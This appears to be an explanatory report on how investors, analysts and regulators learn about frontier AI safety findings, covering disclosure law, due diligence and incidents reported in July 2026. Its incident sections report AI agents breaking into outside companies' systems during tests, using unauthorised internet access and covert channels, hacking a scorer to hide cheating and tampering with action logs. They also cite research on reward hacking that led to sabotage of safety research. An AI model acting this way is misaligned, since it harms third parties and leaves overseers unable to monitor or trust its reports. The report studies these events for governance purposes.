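# How investors and corporate strategists learn about frontier AI safety research

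## Who invests in frontier AI and where safety findings appear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, develop them, and the best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety researchers study whether these models behave as their developers intend and whether they could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by acting against instructions. The labs do much of this research. Independent evaluators, universities and government institutes do the rest, and most of them write for specialists.

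Frontier AI labs need enormous sums of money, mainly for computing power. The people who supply it run pension funds, investment firms and large technology companies, and most have no training in AI research. People disagree about whether safety findings reach these investors and whether the investors would act on them.

### Investors and the people who advise them

Asset owners are institutions that own investment capital, such as pension funds, endowments, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Their trustees owe a legal duty of care to the people whose money it is. Most asset owners delegate much of the work to asset managers such as BlackRock or Vanguard, which buy shares for them and usually vote those shares. Much of this money is in index funds, which hold every company in a published index in proportion to its size. The manager of an index fund therefore does not judge whether a given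 company is a good investment.

Unlisted companies raise money from private funds. A fund's manager, called a general partner, collects commitments from limited partners (often the same pension funds and endowments) and picks the companies. The limited partners typically lock up their money for about ten years and have no say in individual deals. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee who writes a column for Institutional Investor, points out that limited partners learn only what the general partner chooses to share, while holders of listed shares can at least vote and question management. Some limited partners negotiate for fuller reporting, but they have to know what to ask for.

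Strategic investors invest for business reasons beyond the return on their shares. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through its own cloud service. Microsoft has had a similar relationship with OpenAI since 2019. Unlike most pension funds, these companies employ engineers who can read a technical safety report. But they also earn revenue from the labs' growth, so they have less incentive to slow it down, even if they understand the reasons for doing so.

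Analysts and proxy advisers interpret companies for investors. Analysts at banks and brokers publish earnings forecasts and recommendations, and analysts at asset managers produce them for their colleagues. Proxy advisers, the largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. A company's board oversees its management on the shareholders' behalf and may assign a particular risk to a committee, as OpenAI's board has done with its Safety and Security Committee. Directors and corporate strategists at other companies decide whether to buy a lab's products, form a partnership with it or take a stake in it.

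### How an outsider can own part of each lab

Before two share offerings in 2026, the public could invest in Google DeepMind and Meta through a stock exchange, but only indirectly in the other three labs.

| Lab | What an outsider can hold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shares in Alphabet, its parent company |
| Meta | Shares in Meta, which develops its models in-house |
| xAI | Shares in SpaceX, its owner, on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 |
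| Anthropic | Its own shares since 19 November 2026; indirectly, shares in Amazon or Alphabet, which have invested in it |
| OpenAI | Private share sales and private funds only; indirectly, shares in Microsoft, which has a large stake |

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now one part of a rocket and satellite company, and a shareholder cannot buy it separately. Many people own a piece of it without having decided to. When SpaceX listed, index funds tracking $5.79 trillion of assets had ten trading days in which to buy the shares, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The holding is also an odd mixture. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, describes how SpaceX rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, so its shareholders profit from the labs that Grok competes with.

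OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and announced this because it expected a leak, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. In September it ruled out an IPO in 2026 because it was prioritising safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By 1 December it was still raising money privately and had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Buying Microsoft shares remains the simplest way for stock-market investors to gain exposure to OpenAI, since Microsoft held a stake of about 27% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025.

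Anthropic also began with a confidential draft, which SEC staff review before it becomes public. Its shares started trading on 19 November, the Associated Press reported that month, though buyers get very little voting power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that this could lead some investors to value the shares lower. The article also predicted that most institutions would in effect hold all the big AI companies. Such an institution has little reason to compare labs' safety records before buying, though it may still have reasons to care about the worst of them.

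### Where safety findings first appear

Safety findings usually first appear in one of six kinds of document, and rarely in a securities filing or an analyst's note. It helps to know who wrote the document and who controlled its contents.

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model to report its tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It includes results from two tests of whether the model can find previously unknown software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A system card can include only what the lab knew when it wrote the card. Anthropic discovered on 24 July, after publishing the card, that Mythos 5 had got into a real company's systems during a test.

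Labs also publish reports under their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a report comparing Gemini 3 Pro's test results with the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. Some of the work under these frameworks stays inside the company. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) promised to take its completed review to the board's safety committee and to an internal advisory group under its Preparedness Framework, and to publish a technical report.

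Independent evaluators produce a third kind of report. The nonprofits METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which researches AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of OpenAI's July incident on 26 August. OpenAI requested the analysis, limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the models at work, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

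Government institutes also test models. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in the cases Anthropic had disclosed five days earlier.

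Much of the science comes out as preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, posted *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which showed that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks in training went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. An investor who had read it would have recognised a good deal in the events of July 2026. But the paper was written for people who train models, so a fund manager would have had to work out the commercial implications alone.

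Incident disclosures are the easiest of these documents for a non-specialist to follow because they describe something that happened. Either the lab or the victim may write one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) as a victim.

### AI safety, responsible AI and materiality

Many investors already have a policy on AI, but it generally concerns "responsible AI" rather than frontier AI safety. Responsible AI, the investment industry's usual heading, covers bias, privacy, explainability, accountability and the effects on jobs. In his Institutional Investor column, Calvello names some of the bodies that treat these as governance risks: the PRI, a UN-backed network of investors; the CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals; the asset manager Nuveen; and Railpen, which runs the pensions of British railway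 workers. They ask whether a company develops and uses AI fairly, legally and ethically. Calvello distinguishes this from frontier AI safety, which concerns whether the system will do what its makers want at all, including under attack, in unusual situations and as its abilities grow.

A company could answer every question on a bias-and-privacy questionnaire honestly and well without revealing whether it can contain its own models. If a bank's model turns down too many loan applicants from one ethnic group, it may be working exactly as the bank's engineers designed it, and a responsible-AI policy is the right place to catch the problem. But a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test is doing something its developers never asked for and may not notice. The two kinds of problem sometimes overlap, since a break-in that exposes personal data is also a privacy problem.

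Securities law sorts risks differently, by whether they are financially material. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact counts as material when reasonable investors would be substantially likely to care about it in making a decision. For events that may never happen, it held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that one must weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. This test is hard to apply to frontier AI because the magnitude of the worst outcomes is very large and there is no agreed figure for their probability.

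Whether a failure is material also depends on the size of the company. A failure at a lab could be clearly important to someone buying that lab's shares but trivial relative to the earnings of Alphabet or Microsoft. A company also does not have to disclose a material fact as soon as it learns of it. It must disclose the fact when a rule requires a filing, when it sells securities, or when it makes a statement that would be misleading without it. In a private sale, the company discloses the fact to the buyers, and the public may never see it.

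The financial test also excludes harm to other people that costs the company nothing. European sustainability rules use both this test and impact materiality, which covers such harm.

### From lab to investor: the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside companies' systems. Both labs were private and were preparing confidential drafts of a share offering. The dates are unusually well documented, which makes it possible to trace how the news travelled from the testers to investment managers.

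Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In May, an internal team noticed that agents were exchanging messages through an improvised channel and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

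Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, in a notice on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, that nobody yet knew which model was behind it, and that the company had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned from an internal alert on 19 July and further evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported this the same day.

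OpenAI said in its post that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but not how long that had taken. Reuters reported the delay three days later in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify any. OpenAI confirmed the delay in its August report, which said it had learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

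The next details also came out through the press. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on 28 July an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had compromised one of Modal's customers. The same day, OpenAI added to its post that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. According to Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), OpenAI disclosed this after the Reuters reporting.

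Anthropic, by contrast, found its incidents by searching for them after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. A setup error had left test machines connected to the internet, though the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic's account describes them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as intended. This is the company's judgement of itself, and it fits poorly with the account's report that the oldest of the three models worked out that its target was real and carried on.

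Fox Business ran *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) on the evening of publication, and Fortune (2026) followed before nine the next morning. The financial newswire dpa-AFX had covered the OpenAI incident by 28 July in *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026). Company lawyers and executives also had specialist sources. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sent clients an alert on each disclosure, and *An AI Security Facepalm*, from the research firm Forrester, presented the affair to business leaders as a reason to stop thinking of model testing as low-risk.

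Calvello's column, written for asset owners, was online by 3 August, at most four days after Anthropic's disclosure and 13 days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's first serious internal alert came 24 days before its public statement, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. For an investor relying on public sources, most of the delay therefore arose inside the labs. It is unclear how many trustees read the column. Some insiders had better access, such as the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it was briefing regularly. Neither lab's post mentions any separate notice to shareholders, though large private investors may well have been told by phone.

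The July coverage, including Calvello's column, was quick but inaccurate. It repeated OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini in August that this was wrong. The agents could already generate the answer to any task without solving it as intended, but they judged that the automatic scoring might detect this and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating, and they also tampered with the logs of their actions. For anyone judging a lab's controls, this is worse than the original explanation, because monitoring depends on accurate logs. The finding came out five weeks after the headlines, in a 91-page technical document.

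By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries into the OpenAI incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how companies and officials describe the incident, arguing that the phrase "rogue agent" draws attention to the model and away from the managers who decided how to build and run the test. The argument matters to investors because they can ask the board who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and why.

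## The case that existing disclosure is enough

One view holds that investors already get the safety information they need, because US securities law and ordinary financial analysis handle AI as they handle any other risk. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Analysts compete to work out what the disclosures mean for profits, and investors trade on that analysis until the share price reflects their combined judgement. On this view, a pension trustee doesn't need to read a system card, because someone with money at stake has already read it and traded on the contents.

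The SEC's leaders make a similar argument that existing disclosure is enough for AI in general. Their speeches are mostly about ordinary companies that use AI, so the argument needs further support before it can be applied to frontier labs.

### What a company must disclose

In *TSC Industries v. Northway*, the Supreme Court set the reasonable-investor test for materiality and rejected a looser version that would have covered any fact a shareholder *might* consider important. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. The reasonable investor is hypothetical, so one shareholder's strong feelings about AI do not make a fact material. SEC Chair Paul Atkins reads the test more narrowly still. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) argues that reasonable investors' common interest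 is in financial returns, so a fact can be material only if it helps them estimate those returns. Atkins infers this requirement from the Court's test, which does not mention returns.

The materiality test covers unlikely events, because courts applying *Basic v. Levinson* weigh an event's probability against its magnitude. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has a 2% chance this year of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion. The Court set no numerical threshold, but few lawyers would advise leaving this risk out of a prospectus.

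Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the descriptive parts of filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky and to explain how each one affects the company. It discourages companies from including risks that could apply to any business, and requires those that do to put them at the end. The rule does not list specific topics, so it covers material risks from a misbehaving AI model even though it does not mention AI.

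Liability is supposed to keep the disclosures honest. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must prove intent or recklessness. Investors can also sue over misleading warnings about risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet for continuing to describe privacy failures as only a possibility after it had found a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data. By the same reasoning, a lab takes a legal risk if it warns investors that its models could break into another company's systems when it knows that one of them already has.

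The best evidence for this view so far is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with SpaceX's 38 of more than 250. No AI-specific rule required Anthropic to discuss catastrophe, yet it warned that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", and that progress could outrun its ability to evaluate new models. It also told investors that a serious accident at another lab could hurt its business through public backlash and new regulation. Brian Mulberry, the chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this kind of transparency is one of the great things about US capital markets.

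A high page count is weak evidence that a risk section is useful. In February 2026, Atkins and a senior SEC colleague called risk sections excessively long and defensive, and suggested a standard set of baseline risks as one remedy, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

### How analysts and prices turn safety into money

Few fund managers can judge whether a model is aligned, but they know how to estimate the financial effect of a lawsuit. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar interview from before the filing, Lauricella asked the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes what rogue models mean for Anthropic's investors. Rolfes called this "a real investment risk" but preferred to treat it as operational risk, the risk that a company's own systems, staff or procedures fail. It grows as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real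 systems. Rolfes expected it to affect investors through lawsuits, stricter rules, higher security costs, delayed deployments or a loss of trust among business customers.

An analyst can put each of these into a forecast. Settlements and security spending are costs, a delayed launch pushes revenue into later years, and lost trust means fewer customers renew. The July 2026 incidents fit this method fairly well. Whatever the agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face, a shareholder in OpenAI would care about the official inquiries, any compensation, and the cost of tighter controls. But those reasons affect how likely a similar incident is. An analyst who treated the incidents as ordinary security lapses, and ignored the agents' efforts to hide their cheating, would probably underestimate the chance of a repeat.

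Rolfes wanted Anthropic's filing to cover material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. An analyst using this method may therefore mark a lab down for being careful. Safety also took up a small part of the interview. Rolfes named computing power and energy as the biggest hurdles, and when Lauricella asked at the end what to look for in the filing, Rolfes pointed to revenue accounting, costs and gross margin. That emphasis may be right for someone valuing the shares over a few years.

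Analysts can penalise silence as well as bad news. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on factors such as whether the founders would have control. On another item, Anthropic's plans for using several suppliers after 2029, PitchBook warned that failing to present a credible strategy would lower the score and leave a risk premium in the offering price. A risk premium is the extra return investors demand for bearing a risk, which they get by paying less for the shares.

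The last step in the argument is the efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in its classic form in 1970. The relevant version holds that share prices reflect all public information. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100, and a hedge fund reads a new safety report and concludes that there is a 10% chance of regulation that would cut their value by a fifth. If nobody else has allowed for this, the shares are worth $98 to the fund, and it profits by selling until the price falls to that level. A few well-informed traders can thus correct the price for everyone, including an index fund that buys at $98 without reading the report.

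Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information, because then nobody would profit from research. This supports the case for existing disclosure in one respect, since a diligent reader has the most to gain from hard technical documents that most investors ignore. American courts also rely on a version of the efficient-market hypothesis. *Basic v. Levinson* allows them to presume that shareholders relied on a market price that reflected the company's public statements, so a trustee who never read a misleading filing can still join a lawsuit over it.

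A low share price also puts pressure on a company. Uyeda (2025) says in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that investors who dislike a company's governance can decline to invest, and that such companies will face a higher cost of capital and a lower share price. If investors treated poor safety controls the same way, a reckless lab would pay more to finance its computing power than a careful one.

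How far prices respond to safety news is an empirical question, but they can respond only if the shares trade and the facts are public. OpenAI has no public share price, and the share price that covers xAI also reflects a rocket and satellite business.

### Why the SEC has declined to write AI rules

The Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee to advise the agency. On 4 December 2025 the committee voted 14 to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a recommendation on AI disclosure (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). According to The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on directors' and officers' liability, the recommendation is that companies should define what they mean by artificial intelligence, disclose how their boards oversee its use (if they do), and report its material effects on internal operations and on consumers.

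Three SEC commissioners doubted the need for new AI disclosure rules. Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, said that existing rules already let companies tell investors how AI affects their results, risks and business model, and that the SEC should resist writing requirements for every "new thing". Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, asked why uneven disclosure was a problem, given that companies use AI so differently. She thought a rule about board oversight might push companies into creating unnecessary oversight functions, and she did not want the SEC to define an emerging technology. Uyeda warned against using securities law as "a backdoor attempt to regulate AI".

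The SEC has held to this position since. *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (Atkins, 2026) repeated in March 2026 that the ordinary materiality standard should govern AI and that checklists are no substitute for it. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* judged the current Commission unlikely to act on the recommendation. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the SEC's proposal to withdraw its 2024 climate rules, which would have required detailed disclosures on a single topic. Enforcement continues under the general rules. Atkins said in the March speech that the SEC had brought cases over false or exaggerated claims about AI. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their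 use of AI properly.

Nobody on the committee had proposed a rule on frontier safety, so the SEC did not turn one down. The recommendation was about the effects of AI on a company's operations, and the D&O Diary criticised it for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks. A draft that *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes would have placed the guidance under Items 101, 103, 106 and 303 of Regulation S-K, which cover the business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion of results. It did not include Item 105, which covers risk factors. A lab could have complied with the recommendation without disclosing that its models had escaped from a test.

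The first argument against special rules for AI concerns boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers copy from one filing to the next. Before the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in 2011, companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something from the disclosures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this link weakened after the guidance because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. An AI rule could easily have the same effect. But boilerplate is common under the existing rules too. Atkins complained in July that companies include some disclosures only because their peers do, and conceded that the SEC cannot force them to stop.

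Filings also require companies to pay lawyers and consultants, and they take up the time of boards and managers. Atkins connects this burden with a 40% fall in the number of US public companies over the past few decades, and Uyeda worries most about small companies. Frontier labs can afford the lawyers, but they can also stay private, and a private company does not have to publish a prospectus or an annual report. A rule that led a lab to delay listing its shares by a year would leave the public knowing less about it during that time.

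A third argument is that researchers do not agree on how to measure alignment, so the SEC would have to choose a contested measure if it required labs to report how well aligned their models are. Investors would then compare scores that few of them could interpret, and labs would have a reason to improve the score whether or not the models became safer. Deadlines would also cause problems. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules gave companies four business days to report an incident after judging it material. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in was wrong, and the correction took five weeks. A similar deadline would have put the wrong explanation into a securities filing. Still, investors would have had prompt notice of the break-in, and reporting that it had happened did not depend on any disputed science.

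### When investors cannot check a lab's claims

Investors cannot rerun a lab's tests, and most of what they know about its models comes from the lab. Defenders of existing disclosure can reply that this is normal, since shareholders in a drug company cannot repeat its clinical trials either. Those shareholders rely on specialists and the threat of lawsuits. But a regulator also reviews the evidence from drug trials, and auditors check the company's accounts. No outsider has a comparable role at the frontier labs. METR and Redwood Research came closest in August, with an analysis that OpenAI requested and limited to one week.

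A better reply, from economists, is that investors can draw conclusions from silence. Suppose labs' safety controls score evenly from 0 to 100, and each lab knows its own score and can prove it. If investors assume a silent lab is average and value it at 50, every lab above 50 will publish its score. The remaining silent labs then average 25, so those above 25 publish, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. PitchBook applied the same reasoning when it threatened to mark Anthropic down for an unanswered question.

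The argument fails when investors cannot tell whether a company has anything to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. A lab with bad results can then stay silent, and investors cannot distinguish it from labs that never ran the test. The July incidents came close to this. Anthropic searched its past test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure and found an incident from April. It had not known about the incident until then, so it had concealed nothing. Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors but does much less to make it look for problems, so existing disclosure works best for dangers that a lab has already found.

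### When the company does not pay for the harm

The other main objection is that some losses fall on the public rather than the company. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, accepts that Anthropic was unusually thorough. But he writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the harms in its prospectus appear as possible costs to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills because of it. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs to everyone else.

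Supporters of the financial test answer that harm to others tends to cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, and becomes material when it does. Chakravorti partly agrees, arguing that harm to third parties will eventually matter to shareholders too. Company filings are still far from covering all such harm, since half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings were of a kind the company had never disclosed.

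Atkins would add that this is not the SEC's job. He says that "double materiality", which would also count harm to others, has no standing in the case law. If a lab can hurt people without paying for it, legislators can make it liable, and the risk will then belong in its filings under existing rules. This division of labour is coherent, but it depends on legislators acting before the harm occurs. They also cannot easily change the fact that shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, even a perfectly efficient share price would have reflected at most a tenth of it. The rest would fall on other people and businesses, including many businesses that the same investors own.

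## The case that due diligence misses frontier AI risk

Due diligence is the checking investors do for themselves, before committing money and while they hold an investment, beyond what securities law requires companies to tell them. A second view places most of the blame for missing frontier AI risk on due diligence. On this view, investors have long practice in examining risks they cannot observe but have not applied it to AI models that behave in ways their makers never intended. Angelo Calvello made this case in his Institutional Investor column on the July incidents, and suggested that trustees who fail to ask about such behavior may be breaching their legal duty.

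### How investors check what they buy

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) divides due diligence into financial, legal, operational, technical and market checks. For an AI company, the technical check means examining the models and the data behind them, which takes specialists. The paper also quotes a description of due diligence as a way to make the buyer "comfortable enough to go through with the deal". People who want a deal to close have little reason to bring up frontier AI risk if nobody else has.

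Investors in listed companies rely mainly on filings, analysts' notes and meetings with management. In the US, Regulation FD limits what those meetings can add, because a listed company that gives material information to selected investors must generally give it to everyone. A listed lab therefore cannot privately show one pension fund an unpublished, material safety report unless the fund promises confidentiality, in which case the fund could not trade on what it read.

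Before investing, a private fund's manager can read a company's contracts, interview its engineers and write conditions into the deal. But the fund's own investors, the limited partners, mostly examine the manager. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates typically reviews the operations of 200 to 300 private fund managers a year for limited partners. Its questionnaire covers the manager's structure, service providers, valuation, compliance and cybersecurity, according to its *2025 Private Investment Operational DDQ Analysis* (2026).

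Frontier AI risk is hardest for investors to detect in private markets. If a startup's AI system causes serious damage, a pension trustee may hear of it only if the startup tells the fund and the fund's manager passes it on, because there is no public share price to fall and alert the trustee. The manager also decides what the startup is worth, and only 28% of the venture capital funds that Cambridge Associates reviewed used an outside valuation agent. Greyling's *The art of private markets due diligence* (2026) describes returns in these markets as depending almost entirely on the manager's ability. That gives investors good reason to study the manager closely, but it leaves them less time to study the companies. Researchers have also paid more attention to listed shares. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), for example, drew on roundtables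 with 62 institutional investors, most of them from teams that deal with public companies.

### Covenants, kill switches and the duty to ask

Calvello starts with what investors demand for other investments. A credit manager wants audited accounts and covenants, which are promises written into the loan, such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings. A borrower that breaks a covenant may have to repay early or accept new terms. Investors in a quantitative fund, which trades by computer model, ask how the model would have performed on past data and in extreme markets, and how to switch it off. But investors get no audited statement of how an AI model behaves under stress, and no standard covenant gives them rights when a model does something its developers did not intend.

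The comparison with loans is only partly fair. A debt covenant works because both sides agree on how to measure debt and an auditor checks the figure. Alignment has no agreed measure, but researchers can establish that certain events happened. A financing contract could require a lab to tell investors within five days if a model enters an outside company's systems. It could also let investors withhold the next payment if the lab releases a model without the tests its own safety framework requires.

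The legal argument is that a trustee's duty of care covers not just the risks a company discloses but also those a prudent investor would have known to ask about. US law gives this some support. ERISA, the 1974 statute on private-sector pensions, requires trustees to act with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters. The Supreme Court held in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015) that trustees must keep monitoring investments after choosing them. Courts look mainly at how trustees reached a decision, so a trustee who asked about AI safety, recorded the answer and invested anyway would be fairly safe from liability.

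A trustee who never asked about AI models can also argue that hardly anyone else did, since under ERISA, courts compare trustees with others in a similar role. But following custom is not always a sufficient defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few operators supplied them. Those radios were cheap and obviously useful, however. It is less obvious that asking about AI models would protect pensioners, and Calvello cites no case in which a court faulted a trustee for not asking.

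Institutions are clearly exposed to AI. In *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions that together manage over $17 trillion, and 96% of them were investing in AI-related opportunities. That category includes chips and power generation, so the figure does not measure how much any institution would lose from a safety failure at a lab. Calvello calls the risk material and unpriced, but gives no estimate of the loss and no evidence from prices.

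### Five questions and the evidence that would answer them

Calvello would ask the following questions of private equity firms whose portfolio companies build frontier or near-frontier AI into their main product. He does not say what counts as a good answer. The right-hand column lists evidence a fund could reasonably request.

| Question, in paraphrase | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
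| What controls does the company have, and who outside it can confirm that they work? | A report from a named outside tester, giving the version tested, the access the testers had and the failures they found |
| If a control failed, how would the fund find out, and how quickly? | Records of recent alerts and how staff responded; a contract term with a deadline for telling investors |
| Who is accountable, and what could the fund lose if the system harms an outsider? | A named executive; customer contracts and insurance policies, including what they exclude; an estimate of the loss |
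| Who has the authority to halt deployment, and has anyone used it? | The written authority, and a record of a real halt or a rehearsal |
| Does the company draw on any safety framework, even one that somebody else wrote? | The framework's thresholds, the latest results against them and the decisions that followed |

A written policy is poor evidence on any of these points. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have given a respectable answer about detection. Its monitoring raised an alert in June, but staff let the test continue. An investor would have learned more by asking to see the last three alerts and what staff did about each. Halting is similarly hard to judge, because a company that has never halted a system may have had no reason to, or may have nobody willing to make that decision. A rehearsal would help an investor tell which.

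### What funds ask about AI today

Most of the AI questions investors ask fund managers are about the manager's own use of AI. Cambridge Associates asks whether managers use it, whether they have a formal policy and whether they feed confidential information into it. Among venture capital managers, 80% used AI and 22% had a policy. Venture Capital Journal's *Push to draft AI policies into LPAs* reports that limited partners want partnership agreements to include policies on managers' use of AI in fundraising and research. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman Smithfield, every limited partner thought it important for managers to demonstrate AI capabilities, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *LPs unanimous on importance of GPs demonstrating AI capabilities* (2026).

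The standard questionnaires barely cover the AI that portfolio companies build. PRI (2025) publishes the responsible-investment part of the private equity questionnaire from the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), the trade body for fund investors. None of PRI's 24 questions mentions AI. One covers how the manager handles material "sustainability-related incidents", how it discloses them to investors and whether any have occurred in the past three years. A manager could report a rogue AI agent there, but only after deciding that it was a sustainability matter.

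ILPA's separate guidance on AI, the *Responsible AI Quick Guide for Asset Owners* (2024), suggests nine questions for managers about their AI strategy, expertise, policies and controls. The risks it describes are bias, privacy, job losses, carbon emissions and a lack of diversity among AI developers. It advises managers to look into a company's past AI incidents, which could reveal a safety failure, but it doesn't advise them to ask about models that evade their developers' controls.

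*Achieving effective AI governance*, by the pension investor Railpen, sets out eight indicators for judging companies. Railpen expects the companies most dependent on AI to have a director with AI expertise, audit how they identify risks and disclose incidents promptly. Its principles also include mechanisms to override or decommission machines that behave undesirably. These measures would be useful at a frontier lab, but Railpen confines the work to short- and medium-term risks because it considers the long-term ones virtually unknown, and its ten risk categories mostly cover responsible AI concerns.

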